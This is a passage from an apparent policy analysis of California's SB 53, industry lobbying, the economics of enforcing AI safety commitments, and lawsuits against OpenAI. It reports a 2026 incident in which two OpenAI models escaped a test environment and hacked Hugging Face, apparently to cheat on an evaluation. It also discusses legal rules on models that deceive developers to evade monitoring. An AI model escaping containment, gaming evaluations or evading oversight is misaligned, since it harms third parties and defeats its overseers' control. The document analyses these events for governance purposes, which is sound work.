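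The evidence that the companies found the amended text too strict is mixed. They still opposed it, but Meta's quoted objections and the Andreessen Horowitz letter came before the August amendments. OpenAI wrote after the amendments, but its main objection was that the law came from a state, which no amendment to a California bill could have fixed. If Amodei is right that the large companies nearly softened their opposition, OpenAI's federal argument was probably not its only reason for opposing the bill. His account is the main source for the private conversations that might settle this.

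Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had been trying to get the strongest bill possible. The July letter supports this only in part. In it, Anthropic argued that a narrower bill could win broader support, but it also opposed state-prescribed standards on their merits, so it would have wanted a weaker bill even if the votes for a stronger one had been certain. Amodei described the August letter as cautious support, although Anthropic did not ask Newsom in it to sign the bill. He also recalled phoning the governor to repeat the company's position.

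He argued that safety advocates had inadvertently strengthened the coalition that fought AI regulation in 2025 and 2026 by pushing too strong a bill and turning it into a factional fight on social media. He had made a milder version of this complaint at the time, telling Newsom that the bill's proponents had underrated the problem of needless burdens "until very late in the process". The growing number of votes against the bill in the Senate is consistent with his view. But the coalition also had other causes, since Marc Andreessen had published his attack on AI regulation in June 2023, eight months before Wiener introduced the bill.

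## California's SB 53, the transparency law of 2025

A year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener got a frontier AI law past him by leaving out most of what the companies had opposed in that bill. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, follow the practices they publish, and report serious incidents. It contains no duty of reasonable care and no shutdown requirement, and it gives the attorney general no new power to seek an order withdrawing a dangerous model. The Senate gave final approval 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

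### What developers must publish

The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold for the heavier duties, so a conglomerate can't avoid them by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

Under the full text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer's safety framework must describe how the company:

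- decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests for them;
- applies safeguards, and reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight;
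- takes account of national, international and industry standards, updates the framework, and makes sure that its staff follow it.

SB 53 specifies the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about them. Suppose one developer's framework holds back any model that gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon, while another's holds back only models that could help a trained virologist. Both frameworks comply, even though the second developer could release a model that the first would not. A developer must also describe its approach to outside assessment, but the law does not require it to hire an assessor.

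A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer need only list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this is enough. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they cut, and keep the full version for five years.

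The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban applies to smaller frontier developers too.

### What only the state sees

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

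- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury;
- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

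All but the last apply only after harm has happened. If thieves copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to tell California unless someone died or was hurt as a result, by which time the warning would be much less useful. The rule on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. Senator Scott Wiener's press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* calls this rule the first in the world and gives the example of a model that lies in routine testing about how well its safeguards against bioweapon requests are working.

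Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so these summaries may be the only official notice of what those models can do.

The public will see little of this information because the law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from California's public records act. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of incidents without names, but with perhaps five to eight large developers covered, officials may have to leave out most of the detail to keep a company anonymous. Much therefore depends on how state agencies carry out the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*,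 expects their choices to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates on each complaint. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

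These are strong protections, but they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a falsified test result could still report it under California's general whistleblower law, because falsifying results would probably break SB 53. The engineer would have less protection when reporting a danger that broke no law.

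Only the attorney general can sue for a fine, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and 0.01% for a developer with revenue of $10 billion. A company that broke five separate commitments might owe $5 million, though SB 53 doesn't explain how a court should count violations. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year, the equivalent of two maximum fines, on eight staff. That estimate assumed the department would also review incident reports.

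SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that releases a model without a transparency report breaks the law but faces no penalty under it.

### How the bill changed between July and September

SB 53 began as a narrower bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version by 37 votes to 0 in May. On 9 July, three weeks after the governor's expert group published its final report, Wiener turned it into a transparency bill. In his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he called the bill "a work in progress" that he would refine with all stakeholders over the coming weeks.

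A week later an Assembly committee tightened the bill by adding yearly audits by outside firms, and approved it 9 to 0 despite industry objections, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers would define their own protocols, publish them and then have to follow them. Auditors would have checked whether developers followed their protocols, but only from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

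The audits did not last the summer. The bill came out of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 29 August with a weakening amendment, and by 5 September legislators had made dozens more changes. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry. A second article, Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), covers the cuts to fines and whistleblower protection, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the July definitions. The main differences were:

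| Provision | July 2025 drafts | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
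| Events that count together | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Power to update who must comply | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

Halving the casualty threshold made the law stricter, but counting only single incidents may have offset much of that change. If a group used a model to plan three linked attacks that injured 40 people each, the July draft could have treated the 120 injuries as one catastrophe. The signed law would count each attack separately, and none would exceed the threshold of 50.

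It is hard to establish who asked for which cut. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the September changes, including the higher revenue threshold, responded to opponents' concerns. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Twelve days later, Wiener could not recall many of the details, and his staff did not explain the individual edits. Public requests from companies and trade groups are therefore the best available guide, although a match between a request and an amendment doesn't prove that one caused the other.

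### What OpenAI and the opponents wanted

On 11 August, while the audits were still in the bill, OpenAI made its request in a letter to Newsom from its chief global affairs officer. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name SB 53. Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed a similar code elsewhere or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The examples were the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, and agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models.

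OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already committed to work with CAISI, so under its own proposal it would have satisfied California's law without doing anything more. The proposal would also have removed much of the transparency, because developers make their European disclosures privately to a government agency, as Wiener's office pointed out, while SB 53 requires them to publish. California would also have had nothing to enforce if a company signed the code and then broke it.

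Lehane's better argument was that federal agencies can test models more thoroughly than a state can, because they have security expertise and access to sensitive information that a state lacks. That would be a good reason not to create a California testing agency, but SB 53 did not create one. Lehane also warned that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese competitors, who were unlikely to obey them.

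The signed law contains a much narrower version of what OpenAI wanted. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer may then follow it instead. This applies only to incident reports, and European codes do not count. A developer that chooses the federal standards and fails to meet them violates California's law.

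OpenAI also wanted California to spare small developers. In a post about the letter, it wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot" (OpenAI, 2025). A company trying to burden smaller rivals would hardly have asked for this, so OpenAI was more likely trying to avoid new duties than to keep competitors out.

Google and Meta said less in public. In July, TechCrunch's *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* described OpenAI, Google and Meta as more resistant than Anthropic to the push for transparency. None of the three was among the bill's registered opponents, although all three had openly fought SB 1047. This time, most of the public opposition came from trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Business Software Alliance.

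Chamber of Progress gave the most detailed objections, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reproduced. The group argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that a model's "evasion of human control" was too abstract to regulate, and that start-ups would struggle with the paperwork. It also feared that published reports would reveal business strategy to competitors and weaknesses to attackers. Legislators narrowed the definitions and moved most of the paperwork onto large developers, but they kept loss of control as a covered risk, along with the published reports and the duty to justify redactions. Some of the objections were out of date, since the group was still criticising a $100 million computing threshold that the final bill did not contain.

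The fear of exposing weaknesses is reasonable, and the law addresses it by allowing redactions. The complaint about competitors is less persuasive, because several leading developers were already publishing such reports while competing hard.

Andreessen Horowitz opposed state AI regulation in general. Its head of AI policy and its chief legal officer argued that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, risked exceeding the constitutional limits on how states regulate interstate commerce, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. American courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. SB 53 treats developers alike wherever they are based and mostly requires documents, so it would be hard to challenge on those grounds. The argument would be stronger if many states imposed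 conflicting duties on the same model.

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September and praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also argued that the law would stop competition from leading companies to disclose less.

That contrast leaves out SB 1047's liability rules. Anthropic had proposed a version of them in July 2024, but SB 53 created no such liability, and Anthropic did not ask for it when it endorsed the bill. Its public position had therefore moved further towards disclosure alone.

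Anthropic asked for three improvements. It warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and said regulators should be able to update the rules. Three days earlier, legislators had finished amendments that removed a similar power, the attorney general's ability to update the definition of a covered developer. Anthropic did not mention that change or call for the audits to be restored.

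These requests are modest evidence of good faith, because a company that only wanted to head off a stricter law would have had little reason to suggest ways to tighten the mild one. But the requests came after the cuts, when they were unlikely to change the bill.

### How much the law added to existing practice

The law's publication requirements changed little for the most careful developers. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic wrote that the law would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did.

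Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance framework in December 2025 and wrote that much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years, mainly under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It also sorts models into tiers by capability and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

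Anthropic kept its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go further than the law or differ from it. Under SB 53, California can enforce only the promises that a developer chooses to put in its compliance framework. If Anthropic promised an extra safeguard only in the voluntary policy and then dropped it, the company would not have broken its compliance framework, although a misleading statement about the safeguard could still be illegal. There is a reasonable case for the separation, since a company might remove its more ambitious commitments if it had to put them all in an enforceable document.

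The law added more in areas where companies had no settled practice. Developers must now send the state incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and the law protects safety staff who report concerns to the attorney general. Companies had also published safety reports less regularly than their general statements suggested. TechCrunch noted that Google had published the report for one leading model late and that OpenAI had published none for another. A late report would now break the law if the model had passed the compute threshold. For a developer with practices like Anthropic's, SB 53 mostly gave existing work legal backing, and its main practical effect was on developers that had been less consistent.

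### The complaint that legislators watered the law down

People worried about AI risk minded the loss of the audits most. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* played on the expert group's motto, arguing that enforcement was now more "trust" than "verify". Without auditors, the state would depend on incident reports and whistleblowers inside the companies. The change to whistleblower protection makes this worse because fewer people can speak up safely. KQED summed up the result in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

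Critics still saw some value in the law. Transformer suggested that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in later lawsuits. Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, had called explaining safety measures to the public a "bare minimum" even before legislators removed the audits, and it continued to support the bill afterwards.

An incident in July 2026 strengthened the complaint. Two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports no injuries. OpenAI disclosed the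 hack publicly, but it may not have had to report it to California unless the models' behaviour met the law's separate test for deception.

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also create a "moat" against newer competitors. They would do so only if legislators extended them to developers below the law's $500 million threshold. OpenAI made its request after its own failure had made stricter rules more likely, so the request is weak evidence that the company would have sought them without that pressure.

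Amodei responded to the criticism that SB 53 was weak in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries in Chinese translation. He wrote that Anthropic had wanted the strongest bill it could get, and that SB 53 drew in part on an earlier, stronger draft by the company. By his account, Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would support the bill or stay neutral. He added that Anthropic had always called the law a beginning, and that its passage had let the company push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

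The voting record supports part of this. SB 53 passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, and SB 1047 had won a similar number of votes in each house. Since the legislature had been willing to pass a much stricter bill, the cuts were probably made more to get the governor's signature than to win votes. OpenAI, Google and Meta also went from openly opposing the bill in 2024 to not appearing in the register in 2025, as one would expect if the compromise had persuaded them to stay neutral.

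But Newsom had other reasons to sign. SB 53 followed the advice of a group he had appointed, and he might have accepted a version with audits, since they would not have started for more than four years. Amodei did not name the company that needed persuading or describe the stronger draft. Anthropic's public proposal of July 2025 included neither outside audits nor incident reporting, so on those points it was no stronger than SB 53, which critics call watered down. If the private draft went further, Anthropic could strengthen Amodei's account considerably by publishing it.

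## Whether a transparency law can hold companies to their safety promises under competition

SB 53 lets each developer set its own level of safety, so much of its value depends on whether developers keep their promises when doing so hurts their business. Anthropic endorsed the bill and warned that, without it, developers of increasingly powerful models could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. If so, a company might sincerely want a law that restricts it, provided the law restricts its rivals too. Such a law would be a commitment device, an arrangement that penalises breaking a promise later so that others can rely on it now.

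### The race as a game

Researchers made this argument long before there was a bill to apply it to. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down but makes a disaster less likely if that team wins. They found that adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger. In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied similar reasoning to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that competition could make AI companies underinvest in safety, and that companies would cooperate more readily if they had reason to trust one another.

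Suppose two firms have each promised to finish a set of safety tests before releasing a model, and a firm that skips the tests takes customers from the other. The payoffs below are invented and given in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| What the firms do | Without a law | With an expected penalty of 60 for breaking a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their promises | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
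| Only A breaks its promise | 150, 30 | 90, 30 |
| Only B breaks its promise | 30, 150 | 30, 90 |
| Both break their promises | 80, 80 | 20, 20 |

Without a law, each firm earns 50 more by breaking its promise, whatever the other does. Both therefore break their promises and earn 80 each, although each would have earned 100 if both had kept them. An expected penalty of 60 outweighs the gain of 50, so each firm does better by keeping its promise, whatever the other does.

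A firm that would have kept its promise anyway gains the most from the law. Against a careless rival, it earns 30 without the law and 100 with it. Such a company therefore has a selfish reason to support regulation, but this is not regulatory capture, because the public benefits too. It should also want breaches to be easy to detect and heavily penalised, since a weak law would leave it earning 30. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, which had a 30-day grace period for breaches and no outside check, fits this prediction poorly.

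Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A transparency law makes some of that information public. The added danger is probably small for released models, which competitors can test for themselves, and SB 53 keeps the summaries about in-house models confidential.

### What a breach costs

Under SB 53, a large developer facing competitive pressure can be penalised for quietly breaking a safety promise, but not for openly replacing it with a weaker one. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic similarly said the law would ensure that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improved or competition intensified.

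Whether secrecy pays depends on four quantities. Let g be what the company gains by breaking its promise, p the chance of detection, F the fine, and R its other losses if someone finds out, such as lost customers, departing staff and lawsuits. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

p(F + R) ≥ g.

Suppose that skipping a safeguard is worth $50 million to a company, the chance of detection is 50%, and the company would pay SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation, $1 million, if caught. To remove the financial incentive to skip the safeguard, the fine and the other losses from being caught must total at least $100 million, so the other losses must be at least $99 million.

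| Change to the example | Other losses needed to deter a breach |
|---|---|
| None | $99 million |
| No fine at all | $100 million |
| Fine of $10 million, as in the July 2025 drafts | $90 million |
| 90% chance of detection | about $55 million |
| 10% chance of detection | $499 million |
| Gain of $500 million | $999 million |

In the original example, the fine accounts for only 1% of the deterrent. Even the tenfold higher fine that legislators removed would have mattered less than a better chance of detection. The law could still deter breaches by making them easier to find and by creating a public promise that customers or courts can use against the company.

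A gain of $50 million is plausible. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two days, and safeguards can delay a project for far longer. In August 2026 OpenAI said the stronger security it had introduced for training and testing models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It had also paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model with dangerous hacking abilities, until it could add stronger controls. OpenAI was explaining why it wanted such measures to become compulsory, so it had some reason to stress the expense, but companies clearly do face a temptation to skip them.

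A company that openly lowers a safety promise pays no fine and loses only whatever trust the announcement destroys. If losing that trust costs the company $20 million and keeping the original promise would cost $50 million, the company will lower the promise, however severely the state punishes secret breaches. Rivals may then feel free to do the same.

### Late reports and weaker promises

Two releases in spring 2025 show that companies could break voluntary safety promises with few consequences. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without its own safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies received bad press, but neither faced a penalty.

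SB 53 would have helped somewhat in both cases. Google could not have avoided the law by calling a public release experimental, because the duty to report applies when a developer makes a covered model available to others. OpenAI's opinion of whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model would not have mattered, because the law uses a compute threshold. But companies seldom publish how much compute they used, so outsiders might have been unable to tell whether the law required a missing report.

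In the same month, OpenAI added an exception for competition to its *Preparedness Framework*, which commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's.

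Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. If a framework covered by SB 53 included such a clause, a company could use it and still comply with its framework. One careless developer could therefore lead other companies to lawfully reduce their safeguards, one after another. That developer could be a foreign company, or one too small for the law's heavier duties. The state could still enforce the clause's conditions under SB 53. For example, it could seek a fine if OpenAI weakened its safeguards without announcing it.

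### Anthropic's revised pause commitment

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is a harder test, because the company had argued that a law would protect promises from competition. Earlier versions committed it to pause a model's development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped that commitment. It lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and separately lists more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic wrote it "cannot commit to following" on its own. One item that moved to the second list was security strong enough to stop a state-backed attacker from stealing a model.

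Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. By the time a long laboratory trial on biological risk had finished, more powerful models were available.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the safeguards that future models would need might be impossible for one company to implement alone.

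In its new policy, Anthropic makes almost exactly the argument from the game. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic nevertheless let people believe the commitment was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many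 close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks and did not affect the revision. The pause commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the law does not enforce. Even if the commitment had been in the framework that SB 53 requires, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification, as it did anyway.

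The episode supports a narrower version of Anthropic's argument, that a law can protect disclosure from competition. When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, it also promised to disclose more, including a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models and a public list of safety goals. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the revision but came to see it as better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A law that strictly enforced such promises would strengthen that incentive, and the public might learn less about the danger.

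The new policy also includes promises that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic will match its competitors' safety standard, and delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay its models if it has a clear lead but cannot yet make such a case itself. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them, whereas it now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do.

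Transparency laws could make these conditional promises more useful, because a company needs evidence of what its rivals are doing before it can match them. Published frameworks and test results provide some of that evidence, but probably not enough to show that a rival's safeguards work. Anthropic can also act without that evidence. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it announced a delay in training its next model.

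### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had released it without them.

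OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, although it admitted it had no definitive test for this and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

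OpenAI had stated the narrower reading in the safety report it released with the model. It could have avoided most of the dispute by adding that reading to the framework and publishing a justification. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, therefore called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The episode also shows how much room a company has to interpret a promise it drafted itself.

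A second set of allegations, in September, was easier to check. In May OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the reports for the company's next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

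OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It pointed out that it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, while the newer document explained how its practices matched the law. But the Midas Project noted that the older framework does not assess loss of control. That omission matters more after the Hugging Face attack in July.

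The September allegation looks stronger than the February one because a reader can compare the promise with the published reports without resolving a dispute about wording. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. The maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier.

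A small group made both accusations by reading public documents, so SB 53 does make some breaches easy to detect. It does less to show whether a company ran a test or switched on a safeguard, which outsiders can seldom check. For the law to hold companies to their promises, detection also has to lead to a penalty. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

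### California's lawsuit and the other losses

After the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By then his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

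The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that are much older than SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by describing its testing as secure and closely monitored. SB 53 was written for similar accusations, but the older laws offer him stronger remedies. The unfair-competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation. Counted that way, misleading 20,000 customers could bring a penalty of up to $50 million.

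Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In the earlier example, giving up the $50 million gain would supply about half of the other losses needed to deter a breach. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

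Other states and private plaintiffs add to the possible losses. A coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They demanded that it stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. SB 53 gives private citizens no right to sue over a breach, as the National Law Review notes, so they must rely on other laws. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii describes asking a court to pause OpenAI's products there until the company carries out its safety promises, including an earlier pledge to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research.

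These cases support the conclusion that deterrence must come mostly from lawsuits and reputation. They don't yet show that it works, because the California case has only begun and was brought after the attack. The complaint also gives a reason to doubt that failures are likely to be detected. According to Bonta, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. He adds that the company has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents. A developer cannot report a failure it has not noticed, and a state that needs subpoenas to learn about the others will miss some.

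### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A company that expects the state to enforce its promises has a reason to promise less or to use vaguer language. OpenAI exposed itself to the September allegation by committing to assign numbered tiers. If it had promised only to "assess relevant risks appropriately", the Midas Project would have had little to compare with the published reports. If vague wording cut the chance of detecting and proving a breach from 50% to 5% in the deterrence example, the other losses needed to deter the breach would rise from $99 million to $999 million.

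There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Anthropic's February revision replaced lists of safeguards for future models with a recommendation that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, because the company had found the lists too rigid. But Anthropic made that change in its voluntary policy, and its difficulty interpreting its own tests is enough to explain it. A more visible drawback of the law is that readers may mistake the goals in a company's voluntary policy for enforceable promises.

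Legislators could require every framework to name the result that would stop a release, the test that would measure it and the safeguards that would follow, while leaving the company to choose the threshold. This would make promises easier to check without requiring the state to decide how safe a model must be, though a company could still choose a lax threshold. Anthropic moved towards this in 2025 when it asked for SB 53 to require more detail about tests and safeguards. OpenAI went further in August 2026 when it asked for compulsory monitoring and security during development, which would have written some of the safeguards into law.

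Independent audits would help detect broken promises, because an auditor can see whether a company ran the tests it promised. But audits alone might make the promises even vaguer, because a precise promise becomes riskier the more carefully an auditor checks it. Audits would therefore work better combined with minimum content requirements.

In its February policy, Anthropic suggested something stronger than either. It argued that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Reviewers with that power could reject a framework for being vague or lax, but they would also need the kind of discretion that made licensing proposals vulnerable to capture. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that no well-established organisations yet existed to review even its own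 risk reports.

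## New York's RAISE Act and the election spending that followed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53, a less strict frontier AI bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law. Bores then ran for Congress, and AI executives and investors helped pay for campaigns on both sides of the race.

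### From a ban on unreasonable risk to a duty to publish

Under the June bill, a large developer could not have released a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human intervention. The bill would also have required developers to adopt safeguards and review their safety protocols every year, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025).

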